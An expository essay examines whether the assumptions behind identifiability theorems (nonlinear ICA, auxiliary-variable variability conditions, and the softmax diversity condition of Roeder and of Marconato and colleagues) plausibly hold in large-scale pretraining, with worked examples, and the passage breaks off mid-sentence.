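# Do the assumptions of identifiability theorems hold in large-scale pretraining?

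## What identifiability theorems promise, and how they are applied to pretraining

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observable data, so unlimited data would in principle determine the right setting. Researchers have long studied identifiability in factor analysis and econometrics. Over roughly the last ten years, they have extended it to neural networks, where they care less about the parameters than about the hidden variables behind the data.

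Researchers now use identifiability theorems to help explain what networks learn in pretraining, the stage in which a network learns from a huge body of text or images, mostly without human labels. They can often read sentiment or writing style off a language model's internal activity with a simple linear formula, even though nobody told the model what these are. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) propose that text comes from hidden concepts, and that a model that predicts text well enough must recover them. This explanation depends on real corpora and training runs meeting the theorems' assumptions.

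*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a simple example to show how a model can fail to be identifiable. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ. The long-run share of heads is θ, so the model is identifiable. Now suppose a computer replaces the coin. It draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The share of heads now depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability of heads as a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10. Neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can tell these two settings apart, because the problem is in the model itself.

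### A photograph and its ingredients

*An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) suggests thinking of a photograph as the output of a renderer, which takes an object, its position and the lighting and produces pixels. The inputs are the latent factors, the hidden variables that helped produce the data. The renderer is the mixing function, the unknown map from the latent factors to the observed data. In symbols, x = g(z), where z is the list of factors, g the mixing function and x the photograph. The mixing function and the distribution of the factors together make up the generating process.

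During training, a network receives x but never z. It computes a representation f(x), a list of numbers, and researchers hope that f undoes g.

Photographs alone can never determine the underlying factors exactly. Nothing in them determines whether position or lighting comes first in the list, and the same colour can be described by RGB values or by hue, saturation and brightness. Theorists therefore use a weaker standard. A model is identifiable up to a class of transformations if any two solutions that fit the data equally well differ only by a transformation in that class. In the usual target for nonlinear mixing, as defined in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), the factors may be reordered and each may be rescaled separately, even by a nonlinear function such as the cube of the position, but no coordinate may mix two factors.

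The meaning of each coordinate in a representation depends on which class of transformations a theorem allows. If it allows only reordering and rescaling, each coordinate corresponds to one factor. Many theorems about pretraining allow any invertible linear map. Lighting is then a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a researcher can find the weights using photographs labelled by lighting. But a single coordinate need not correspond to any one factor, and without labels the researcher can't tell which direction represents lighting alone and which represents lighting plus a bit of position.

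### Why more data does not settle it

Take two factors, position z₁ and lighting z₂, and suppose that they are independent standard Gaussians (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1). Turn them through 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. This is because the joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and rotation does not change that distance.

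A second renderer could rotate u₁ and u₂ back by 45 degrees and pass the results to the first renderer. It would produce the same photographs with the same frequencies. In the first renderer's account of the data, one factor moves the object and the other changes the light. In the second's, raising u₁ by one unit both moves the object by about 0.71 and dims the light by about 0.71. Both accounts have independent factors and fit the data perfectly. Any other angle would work too, so there are infinitely many such accounts.

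Gaussians are a special case, though. Two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other close to zero. The new coordinates are therefore dependent, so they can't be the original factors. Independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods that look for independent hidden variables, is based on this idea. If the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one factor is Gaussian, ICA recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the intuition using the central limit theorem. A mixture of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the least Gaussian combinations.

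Photographs are not linear mixtures, since sliding a cup across a table does not add a fixed pattern to the pixels. The guarantee for linear mixtures does not extend to nonlinear ones. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than order and scale.

One method for constructing a false solution goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952. Given two observed quantities, x₁ and x₂, the method keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with its percentile among all cases that share the same x₁. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. The method therefore produces two independent "factors" from any smooth data, including, as Gresele and colleagues note, data whose real factors were never independent. Starting from an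 arbitrary blend of x₁ and x₂ instead of x₁ gives a different pair.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave the result the form that machine learning researchers now cite. "Disentangled" here means that a change in one true factor changes one entry of the representation. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a density, and the proof reuses the rotation above:

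1. Put each factor through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform.
2. Turn each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate, using a matrix with no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

The output has exactly the distribution of the original factors, and every new factor depends on every old one. Uniform factors, which are identifiable under linear mixing, are therefore not identifiable under nonlinear mixing. Nor can they be recovered up to a linear map, because the rotation sits between two nonlinear steps. Unless the original factors were Gaussian, the new factors are in general not linear functions of them. Dropping the assumption that the factors are independent does not solve the problem. Gresele and colleagues point out that when samples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, no assumption about the distribution of the factors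 is enough by itself to make them identifiable.

Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments, training more than 12,000 models with six methods designed for disentanglement, seven image data sets and 50 random seeds per setting. The random seed and the tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good runs without the true labels. The networks were small and the images mostly synthetic, so the numbers do not carry over to a modern image model, but the results do suggest that the ambiguity arises in practice as well as in theory.

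The theorems rule out a guarantee based on independence and unlimited data alone, but recovering the true factors may still be possible under further assumptions. Hyvarinen and Pajunen showed that with two factors the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally, and some other conditions hold. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real generating processes may have structure that leads some models to the right solution. In either case, something beyond the distribution of the data has to favour the true factors over rotated versions of them, and anyone who claims that pretraining finds the true factors should explain what it is.

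When the mixing is linear, as in the Gaussian example, one shift in the factors' distribution may be enough to identify them. Suppose the photographs come from two websites, and on the second the lighting has variance 4 instead of 1. On that site the covariance of u₁ and u₂ is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The rotated factors are now correlated, so a method that requires independent factors within each site rules them out. The website is an auxiliary variable, which is an observed quantity, such as a source, date or label, that changes the distribution of the latent factors. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) is part of the work that extends this idea to curved mixing. One shift is no longer enough there, and the theorems require the auxiliary variable to shift the factors in enough independent ways, which is called a variability condition.

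### The same answer or the right answer

Researchers use "identifiable" in two senses. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Both definitions concern the population optimum, which is the solution or set of solutions with the lowest possible loss given unlimited data.

Statistical identifiability means that every optimal training run yields the same representation up to a simple transformation. For any two optimal representations f and f′, some transformation h in an allowed class brings h(f′(x)) to within a small distance ε of f(x). Structural identifiability means that every optimal run recovers the true latent factors u(x) up to a simple transformation. For any optimal f, some h in the allowed class brings h(f(x)) to within ε of u(x). Setting ε to zero gives the exact versions. The allowed class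 might be all invertible linear maps, only rigid transformations (rotations, reflections and shifts), or only reorderings with sign changes.

Linear regression illustrates the gap between identifying a parameter and recovering the real process. If data follow a curve, everyone who fits a straight line to unlimited data gets the same slope, so the slope is statistically identifiable, but the process that generated the data has no such slope. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the generating process that a theorem or method assumes and the real one. Nelson and colleagues observe that the fit still recovers the straight line nearest to the curve. Someone who assumes the process is linear would mistake that line for the process itself.

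Structural identifiability is the stronger property. If every run recovers the true factors up to a simple change, then all the runs agree with one another, under a mild condition on the class of changes. But runs can agree without recovering the factors in this way. Two networks that both store u₁ and u₂ from the rotation example agree perfectly, yet neither has a coordinate for lighting. With nonlinear mixing, they could even agree on a scrambled version of the factors from which no weighted sum could recover them.

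A claim about human concepts therefore needs structural identifiability. The claim "this network represents lighting" relates the network to something outside it, so agreement between two networks cannot establish it, however closely they agree. This distinction is easy to miss in the literature on language models. The best-known theorem there, by Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues, shows that optimal models of a certain form have the same final representation up to a linear map. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* that this theorem relates one learned representation to another, not to the true factors.

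### The argument, premise by premise

Several groups have tried to connect learned representations to the true factors that generate the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues study image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting labels. They assume that each class has a centre on a sphere of latent factors, that the examples of a class scatter evenly around its centre, and that no two settings of the factors give the same image. Given enough well-spread classes, a network at the global optimum then recovers the factors up to a linear map. Liu and colleagues study next-token prediction, where a network predicts the next word or word fragment. In their model, discrete concepts generate both the context and the next token, and the network's representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context.

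Behind the differences in detail there is a common argument:

1. The data has a true set of latent factors, and a well-behaved mixing function turned them into pixels or words.
2. The corpus supplies extra structure: side information, multiple views, interventions or sparsity.
3. The training objective uses that structure.
4. The trained network is close enough to the population optimum.

Therefore the network's representation contains the true factors, up to simple changes.

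"Well-behaved" in premise 1 usually means smooth and invertible, so that the photograph determines its ingredients. Some theorems have weaker requirements. Liu and colleagues allow a sentence to leave part of the speaker's intent undetermined, so their result is approximate. The theorems' conclusion applies to whatever factors generated the data, so an argument about human concepts must also assume that those factors are the human concepts, which mathematics cannot establish. Liu and colleagues build in this assumption by defining their latent variables as human-interpretable concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) does the same by defining a concept as a discrete latent variable whose values are attributes such as tense, sentiment or topic. These definitions are reasonable for setting up a theorem, but they mean that the theorem cannot serve as evidence that text really comes from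 such variables.

Premise 2 requires only one kind of extra structure, because the theorems are alternatives. Side information is an auxiliary variable, such as the website above. Views are observations that share some latent factors, such as two crops of one photograph or a picture and its caption. An intervention changes the mechanism that sets one latent factor, as when someone relights a scene, but searching an archive for dark pictures is not an intervention. Sparsity can mean that each factor affects only a few observed variables, and *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives conditions of this kind that need no auxiliary variable.

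The argument therefore needs only one of these to hold, but that one must hold in full. A corpus with half the variation that one theorem requires and half the views that another requires satisfies neither, so the argument would need a new theorem for the combination. The same theorem must also support the rest of the argument, which premise 3 addresses. Recording the source of every page doesn't help if the training objective ignores sources, because the rotated solution then has the same loss as the true one.

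Premise 2 can also be relaxed if premise 1 is made much stronger. If the mixing function is restricted enough, the corpus need not supply anything extra. Nelson and colleagues prove a result of this type for independent, non-Gaussian factors when the mixing function nearly preserves distances, so that equal steps in a factor make roughly equal changes in the image. In their example, a white square slides across a black background, and each small step flips the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it) rebuilds the input perfectly and its decoder also nearly preserves distances, it approximately recovers such factors up to a rotation, which ordinary linear ICA can then remove.

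Of the theorems' premises, Premise 4 is the furthest from engineering practice. Liu and colleagues assume enough data, a flexible enough architecture and proper optimisation, which they rightly call standard assumptions in the field. In their 2025 position paper, Reizinger and colleagues list infinite data and training to convergence among the idealisations that most of this work shares. An exact theorem about the optimum does not by itself apply to a network that stops slightly short of it.

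The premises of an identifiability theorem are meant to be sufficient for its conclusion, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. If one of them fails for web text, language models may still represent sentiment, perhaps because their architecture or gradient descent makes such solutions more likely. But the theorem would no longer explain why they do, or give a reason to expect the same of concepts that nobody has looked for yet.

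The conclusion is hard to test directly on a web corpus because the true factors are unknown. Researchers usually use synthetic data instead, where they choose the factors themselves, and score how well the learned representation matches them. A common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which finds the best pairing of learned coordinates with true factors and averages the correlations, giving a number from 0 to 1. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) shows that such scores also depend on assumptions about the generating process and the network, and that when those assumptions fail, a score can be high even if the network hasn't recovered the factors, or low even if it has.

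## Side information: whether web corpora vary as the theorems require

A scraped web page comes with an address, a language, often a date and sometimes an author. Any of these could serve as an auxiliary variable and satisfy premise 2 if it changes the latent factors as the theorems require. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) states this requirement in the form that much later work builds on.

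### The theorem and its proof

Write u for the auxiliary variable and n for the number of latent factors. The theorem makes three assumptions about the data:

- The factors are independent given u. Among the pages of one website, for example, the topic must tell you nothing about the tone. Across the whole corpus the two may be related.
- A smooth, invertible mixing function turns the factors into data, and it is the same function for every value of u.
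- The variability condition holds: there are 2n+1 values of u whose effects on the factors are linearly independent.

Under the first assumption, the log-density of the factors is a sum, log p(z|u) = q₁(z₁,u) + … + qₙ(zₙ,u). The first and second derivatives of each qᵢ with respect to zᵢ form a vector w(z,u) of 2n numbers. The third assumption requires that at every point z there are values u₀, u₁, …, u₂ₙ for which the 2n differences w(z,uⱼ) − w(z,u₀) are linearly independent, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the others.

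The theorem also assumes a specific training task, in which a network learns to distinguish real pairs (x,u) from pairs with a randomly shuffled u. The network's score for a pair must be a sum of terms, each combining u with a single coordinate of the representation. With unlimited data, every coordinate then matches one true factor, up to an invertible rescaling.

The proof compares the learned coordinates y with the true factors, written as functions of them, zᵢ = vᵢ(y).

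1. For a perfect classifier, the sum of single-coordinate terms equals the sum of the qᵢ(vᵢ(y),u) minus a term that does not contain u.
2. Differentiate both sides with respect to two different learned coordinates, yⱼ and yₖ. The left side vanishes, because no term on it contains both. On the right, each factor contributes one term with its curvature and one with its slope:

   Σᵢ [ qᵢ″ · (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) + qᵢ′ · ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ ] = c(y).

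3. Write this equation for each of the 2n+1 values of u and subtract the one for u₀ from the rest. The term c(y) cancels. What remains is 2n equations with zero on the right, in 2n unknowns: the products of derivatives and the second derivatives of v.
4. Linear independence forces all the unknowns to be zero. So no true factor changes with two learned coordinates at once. Because v is smooth and invertible, the pairing of factors with coordinates also can't switch between one region and another.

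Step 2 requires the factors to be independent given u, because each dependent pair would add a term. Step 3 requires a fixed mixing function, because if the function changed with u, v would change too and the equations would no longer share their unknowns. The count of 2n+1 comes from two unknowns for each of the n factors, plus one baseline.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for generative models, which learn to produce the data instead of classifying pairs. It allows more observed variables than factors, and noise added to the observations. Each factor's distribution must belong to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. With k adjustable parameters per factor, the theorem needs nk+1 values of u. A Gaussian whose mean and variance both change has k = 2, which again gives 2n+1. If only the variance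 changes, n+1 values are enough.

The result is weaker if only the means of the Gaussian factors vary with u. Khemakhem and colleagues show that the factors are then identifiable only up to an invertible linear map, however many values u takes, because rotating independent Gaussians with shifted means can produce other independent Gaussians with shifted means. A linear function could still recover sentiment from such a representation.

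The theorem as it stands covers continuous data such as pixel intensities, so it does not apply to text, which is discrete, whatever the choice of u. The published version of the paper extended the theorem to discrete observations, but the researchers later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations still suggest that recovery from discrete data is possible.

### Two factors and two sources

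A small example with linear mixing shows what "linearly independent effects" rules out. Two independent Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂, each have variance 1 on a first website. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives r₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and r₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which fit this website's data equally well.

Suppose a second website multiplies both variances by 4. The covariance of r₁ and r₂ there is (4 − 4)/2 = 0, so they are still independent and the rotation still can't be detected. The second website has only stretched everything by a factor of two. Adding more websites with equal variances, such as 9 and 9, would not help.

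Suppose the second website multiplies the variances by 4 and 9 instead. The covariance of r₁ and r₂ is then (4 − 9)/2 = −2.5. Each has variance 6.5, so their correlation is about −0.38, which rules them out as the factors. Rotating the factors through an angle θ gives a covariance of −2.5 sin 2θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. Those rotations only swap the factors or flip their signs, so data from the two websites are enough to recover the factors up to order and sign.

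Curved mixing requires a third website, since n+1 is 3 when only the variances change. A website with variances of 9 and 4 would do. The theorem holds however small the changes in variance are, as long as they are not proportional, but small changes make the factors harder to learn. With variances of 4 and 4.1 on the second website, the factors are still identifiable in principle, but the wrongly rotated pair has a correlation of only −0.01 there, which a learner would need a great deal of data to detect.

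### The count is the easy part

A model with 1,000 latent factors needs 2,001 suitable values of u, and a web crawl covers far more websites than that. Khemakhem and colleagues also show that if the parameters of the factors' distributions vary randomly and independently across values of u, the required matrix is invertible with probability one, which meets the condition. Even a one-dimensional u can be enough. In their example, u is a single positive number and the two factors have variances u and u², which change with u in different enough ways to meet the condition.

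They built this kind of variation into their main simulation. They drew five factors in 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, chose the parameters independently for every factor and segment, and mixed the factors with a neural network. Their model, which was given the segment labels, reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two disentanglement methods recovered the factors poorly. The experiment confirms that the theorem can work in practice with a handful of factors, but it provides no evidence that websites vary as these simulated segments do.

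Websites probably do not vary as the theorems require. From a gossip forum to a medical journal, sentences get longer, vocabulary gets more technical, spelling improves and jokes disappear, all together. If a few such scales account for most of the differences between sites, then even thousands of sites vary strongly in only a few directions. They may also vary in other directions, but those differences would be small, like the difference between variances of 4 and 4.1.

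Independence given u is harder still to satisfy. A newspaper's obituaries are sombre and formal, and its football reports are neither, so topic predicts tone even when the website is fixed. One could use the newspaper section as u instead, and the dependence would be weaker within obituaries. But some factors depend on each other because one causes the other. People use umbrellas when it rains, so rain and umbrellas appear together in photographs from any source. Conditioning on the source removes that dependence only if the source is so narrow that one of the two factors hardly varies.

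*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the factors influence one another instead of assuming they are independent given u, but it requires 2n + |M| + 1 values of u rather than 2n + 1. Here |M| is the number of pairs of factors that remain directly dependent given all the others. For 1,000 factors, each directly dependent on ten others, |M| is 5,000 and the required number of values rises from 2,001 to 7,001. If every pair were directly dependent, it would be 501,501. *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes a different assumption, allowing noise of almost any form and a mixing function that cannot be inverted, but it keeps both independence given u and the requirement of 2n + 1 values.

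A large crawl might still have enough sources, but the conclusion is also weaker. Ng and colleagues recover blocks of factors, such as all the causes of a given label, and the factors within a block may remain mixed. They tested their method on two image collections, Office-Home and PACS, each with four domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Their theorem requires more than four domains for even two factors. The method still beat the best earlier one on Office-Home by about one percentage point of accuracy on average. Accuracy can therefore improve even where the variability condition fails, so a useful representation is not evidence that the condition holds.

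### Candidates in real corpora

Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest time, class labels, related text and the history of a sequence as possible choices of u. The table compares these and other candidates with the theorem's requirements. The last two columns are judgements about typical corpora, not measurements.

| Candidate for u | Does the corpus record it? | Does training use it? | Does it move factors separately? | Are factors independent given it? |
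|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Yes | Not in plain next-token prediction | In part; features of style move together | No; topic still predicts tone |
| Language | Usually, as a guess by software | Only as part of the text | Little; it mostly changes the wording | No |
| Date | Patchily | Only if it appears in the text | Weakly; events shift topic and tone together | No |
| Author | Sometimes | Only if it appears in the text | Better, since authors differ in many ways | No; people write differently about different subjects |
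| Class label | In labelled image collections | Yes, in supervised training | In part | Doubtful |
| Caption | In image–text collections | Yes, in image–text training | Probably, given how varied captions are | Doubtful |
| Preceding context | Always | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |

Language also fails as the side information u, because the theorem requires one mixing function for all values of u, and a change of language alters how the same content becomes words. Treating language as a latent factor would keep a single mixing function, but that factor would then be constant for each value of u, and the proof requires every factor to have a smooth density.

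The training objective does not single out website, date or author. A developer could give the model u by putting the web address at the top of every page. But the theorem also requires a score that combines u with one coordinate at a time. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, treats the address as more text and may combine it with everything else in arbitrary ways.

Training a network to predict the website from the page would come closer. In Hyvärinen and colleagues' second theorem, which covers exponential families, the score is mainly a dot product between a representation of x and a vector for u, and the representation recovers the factors' relevant statistics up to a linear map. In practice, however, a network may classify well without recovering the factors, as Khemakhem and colleagues showed for a method that predicts the segment of a time series from a data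 point. They made the mean of one observed variable differ so strongly between segments that the network could identify the segment from that variable alone. A site's menu or copyright line could identify the site just as easily.

Labels and captions look more promising because some kinds of pretraining include them in the training objective. The 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection would be enough for 499 factors. The source of the labels is a problem, though, because Hyvärinen and colleagues warn against computing u from x. For example, if x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u = x₁, then z₁ = u − z₂, so fixing u makes the two factors dependent even if they were independent before. They conclude that u must contain information that x does not.

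Labels that annotators assign by looking at a photograph have a similar problem. If people call a picture a portrait when the face is large or the background is blurred, then among pictures labelled "portrait", a small face implies a blurred background. Captions that software generates from the pixels have the same problem, as do language tags and topic labels computed from a page. A photographer's caption is better because some of its content comes from knowing where and when the picture was taken, rather than from the image.

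Preceding context is the only candidate for the auxiliary variable u that every language model uses at every step. If the context is u, the theorem's conditions apply to the continuation x. A single token cannot determine a thousand factors, so if x is one token, the mixing function is not invertible. A whole paragraph might determine them, but then its factors must be independent given the preceding text. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption for physical systems such as a drone on video. It lets every present factor depend on all the past ones, but each factor also receives its own random disturbance, and these disturbances must be independent given the auxiliary variable. In text they rarely are. When a story turns unexpectedly to a funeral, for example, the subject, mood and vocabulary all change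 together.

One can also swap the roles, with the context as x and the next token as u. This leads to the diversity condition for softmax models, which derives from the variability condition.

### Recovering concepts from classes

In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) try to replace the variability condition with one about which concepts belong to which classes. They compare this to how a child learns what a shell is by seeing turtles next to sharks. The classes are observed labels, the concepts are latent factors, and a table of zeros and ones records which classes affect which concepts. Their condition does not require 2n+1 classes.

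Their condition, Structural Diversity, requires that each concept be present in some class and that the classes without it together have every other concept. For example, suppose the classes are zebras (stripes and hooves), horses (hooves), tigers (stripes and claws) and lions (claws). Stripes meet the condition because horses and lions lack stripes and together have hooves and claws. Hooves meet it because tigers lack hooves but have stripes and claws, and claws meet it because zebras lack claws but have stripes and hooves. The concept "four legs" would fail because no class lacks it.

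In effect, the condition requires that no concept be present in every class where some other concept is present. A small number of classes can be enough. With 13 classes, each of 1,000 concepts can have a different set of six, since there are 1,716 such sets and none contains another. But real concepts are often nested. Everything with hooves has legs, and everything with feathers has wings, so "legs" and "wings" violate the condition if the list of concepts also includes hooves and feathers. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all bark and are all furry, where comparing breeds cannot separate barking from furriness.

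Their partial guarantees help here. For any two classes, the learned coordinates for concepts that only one class has do not change with the concepts of the other. Comparing zebras with horses therefore separates stripes from hooves and legs, even though "four legs" fails the full condition. Comparing zebras with lions separates stripes and hooves from claws and legs, but stripes and hooves may stay mixed with each other. The same reasoning extends to larger sets of classes. Concepts that no class affects, such as lighting, are recovered as one block unless a further condition on how they affect the pixels separates them. This improves on most earlier theorems, which guarantee nothing once their condition fails for a single factor.

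The other assumptions are still demanding. The mixing function must be smooth and invertible, and the concepts that depend on class must be independent given the classes. Zheng and colleagues defend the latter with the example of wings and feathers, which are related in general but, they argue, independent among birds. Penguins seem to be a counterexample, since their wings and feathers are both short and stiff. The proof also differentiates the concepts with respect to the class variables, which treats class membership as continuous, although an animal is either a zebra or not. Finally, the learned model must use no more links between classes and concepts than the true process does. Zheng and colleagues encourage this in their experiments with a penalty on those links, which ordinary pretraining lacks.

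On synthetic data, with 10,000 samples and ten runs per setting, their method recovered the true concepts better when the data met the structural condition than when it did not. In another test, they dropped the structural condition and drew the concepts from n+1 zero-mean Gaussians with different variances, and recovery became unreliable. They present this as a violation of the 2n+1 rule, but Khemakhem and colleagues require only n+1 values when only the variances of Gaussian factors change. The poor scores therefore suggest that the minimum number of values is not enough for a real training run.

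Zheng and colleagues also trained on real images. For pullovers in a set of clothing images, the coordinates that varied most seemed to control sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width, and for ankle boots one seemed to control heel height. The true factors are unknown, so the researchers named these coordinates by looking at how the reconstructed images changed. On FFHQ, a more complex set of 70,000 face photographs, the concepts stayed entangled. A single coordinate for age changed skin, eyes and face shape together, and one for makeup changed lipstick, eye shadow and powder. The researchers interpreted this as the partial guarantee holding, with each group of concepts recovered as a group. That may be right, but without the true factors to compare against, we can't tell from the pictures whether other assumptions failed instead.

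The theorem strengthens the case for image models trained on many well-chosen classes, where it can guarantee that some concepts are identifiable even if others overlap. It does much less to support premise 2 in web-scale pretraining. It doesn't require thousands of values of u, which a web crawl could probably supply anyway, and it relaxes the requirement for separate effects. But it still requires independence given the class, even for the partial guarantees. A language model trained on unlabelled pages also has no classes to compare unless someone treats websites or authors as classes and changes the training objective to use them.

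## Next-token prediction: what its diversity condition guarantees

At every step, a language model predicts the next token y from a context x. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved an identifiability theorem in which the next token can serve as the auxiliary variable, so no other side information is needed. The theorem covers a family of networks that includes GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers.

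All of these networks turn vectors into probabilities with a softmax:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Here f(x) is the embedding, the vector that the network computes from the context just before the softmax. The network also stores a vector g(y) for every possible next token, called the unembedding (so g no longer stands for the mixing function). Both vectors have d coordinates, and d is the network's width. The larger the dot product of f(x) and g(y), the likelier the token. If the final layer also adds a separate bias for each token, an extra coordinate fixed at 1 absorbs it.

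### Equal predictions, linearly related embeddings

Suppose two networks of width d, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give every token the same probability after every context.

1. Pick a reference token y₀. Dividing the probability of y by that of y₀ cancels the sum in the softmax, which leaves log [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)] = (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x).
2. The left side is the same for both networks, so (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).
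3. Choose d more tokens and make their differences from g(y₀) the columns of a matrix G. Do the same in the second network to get G′. Then Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x).
4. If G and G′ are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (G′ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀ.

The matrix A does not contain x, so a single linear map relates the two networks' embeddings for all contexts.

The result can't be strengthened beyond a linear map. For example, an embedding (2, 1) and an unembedding difference (1, 3) have a dot product of 5. Suppose a second network adds the second coordinate of every embedding to the first, and subtracts the first coordinate of every unembedding from the second. The vectors become (3, 1) and (1, 2), and their dot product is still 5. The same cancellation happens for every context and token, so the predictions do not change. But the first coordinate of each new embedding is now the sum of two old ones. Angles also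 change. Two contexts with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) move to (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the angle between them falls from 90 degrees to 45. Predictions therefore do not determine the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which people often use to judge how alike two texts are.

### A condition on the model's own vectors

Step 4 relies on the diversity condition. The version in *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) requires that a model's embeddings span the whole d-dimensional space and that the differences between its unembeddings also span it.

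A model with 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,000 has 49,999 unembedding differences from the reference token, and only 4,000 of them need to be linearly independent. The unembeddings fail this requirement only if all 49,999 differences satisfy the same linear equation. Roeder and colleagues argue that this has probability zero for a network with random initial weights and step-by-step updates. Nelson and colleagues show that the requirement on the unembeddings amounts to their covariance matrix having no zero eigenvalue, which anyone with the weights can check. But an eigenvalue of one billionth also passes, so a model can meet the condition while hardly using some of its directions.

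Image classifiers often can't meet it. With 1,000 classes there are only 999 differences, and these cannot span a final layer of 2,048 dimensions.

The diversity condition concerns only vectors inside the network, which makes it easy to check but also limits what we can infer about the world from the theorem. The variability condition was much harder to satisfy because it concerns the true latent factors and how much they shift between websites or classes.

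### Networks of different widths

An invertible matrix cannot relate embeddings of 2,048 dimensions to embeddings of 4,096. Marconato and colleagues extend the theorem to pairs of networks whose embeddings differ in dimension, and to networks that fail the diversity condition, by separating the part of each vector that affects predictions from the part that does not.

For example, suppose a network has three-dimensional embeddings but all its unembedding differences lie in a plane. The component of an embedding perpendicular to that plane has zero dot product with every difference, so it doesn't affect the predictions. It could be zero, the square of another coordinate, or a random number for each context.

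Let F be the span of the embeddings and G₀ the span of the unembedding differences. Projecting G₀ onto F gives a subspace M, and projecting F onto G₀ gives a subspace N. The dot product of an embedding and an unembedding difference depends only on the embedding's component in M and the difference's component in N. M and N have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. This dimension equals the rank of the table of log-probability ratios, with a row for each context and a column for each token, so it depends only on the model's predictions.

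They then prove that two networks make the same predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps relate their components in M and in N, with the two maps matched so that dot products agree. They call this relation extended linear equivalence. If the networks have the same width and one is diverse, M and N are the whole space and the theorem reduces to that of Roeder and colleagues.

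For the image classifier with 1,000 classes, at least 1,049 of the 2,048 dimensions are outside M. A researcher who trains a probe on the full vector may find a concept in one classifier and miss it in another that makes identical predictions. The extension has a different limitation in language models, where a larger model usually predicts better than a smaller one. Their predictions therefore differ, and nearly equal predictions guarantee much less than identical ones.

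### Linear properties that hold in all or none

Marconato and colleagues use the extended theorem to ask why so many language models have the same linear structure. In one of their examples, a question such as "What is the written language?" follows a text such as "All roads lead to Rome". A network represents the question linearly if, in the directions that matter for the answer, the embedding of text plus question is a fixed linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant. A linear probe on the text's embedding can then reproduce the probabilities the network would assign to each answer.

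When the diversity condition holds and the linear function covers the whole space, the proof that equivalent networks share this property is one substitution. Write s for the text, q for the question and sq for the two together, and suppose f(sq) = Bf(s) + a. In an equivalent network f′ = Af, so

f′(sq) = ABA⁻¹f′(s) + Aa,

which has the same form. Without diversity, the result still holds as long as the property only involves directions inside M and N. So either all networks with the same predictions represent the question linearly or none do.

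Parallel vectors give a second example. The difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is often nearly parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that the two are parallel within N exactly when there is a nonzero constant β such that, for every context s,
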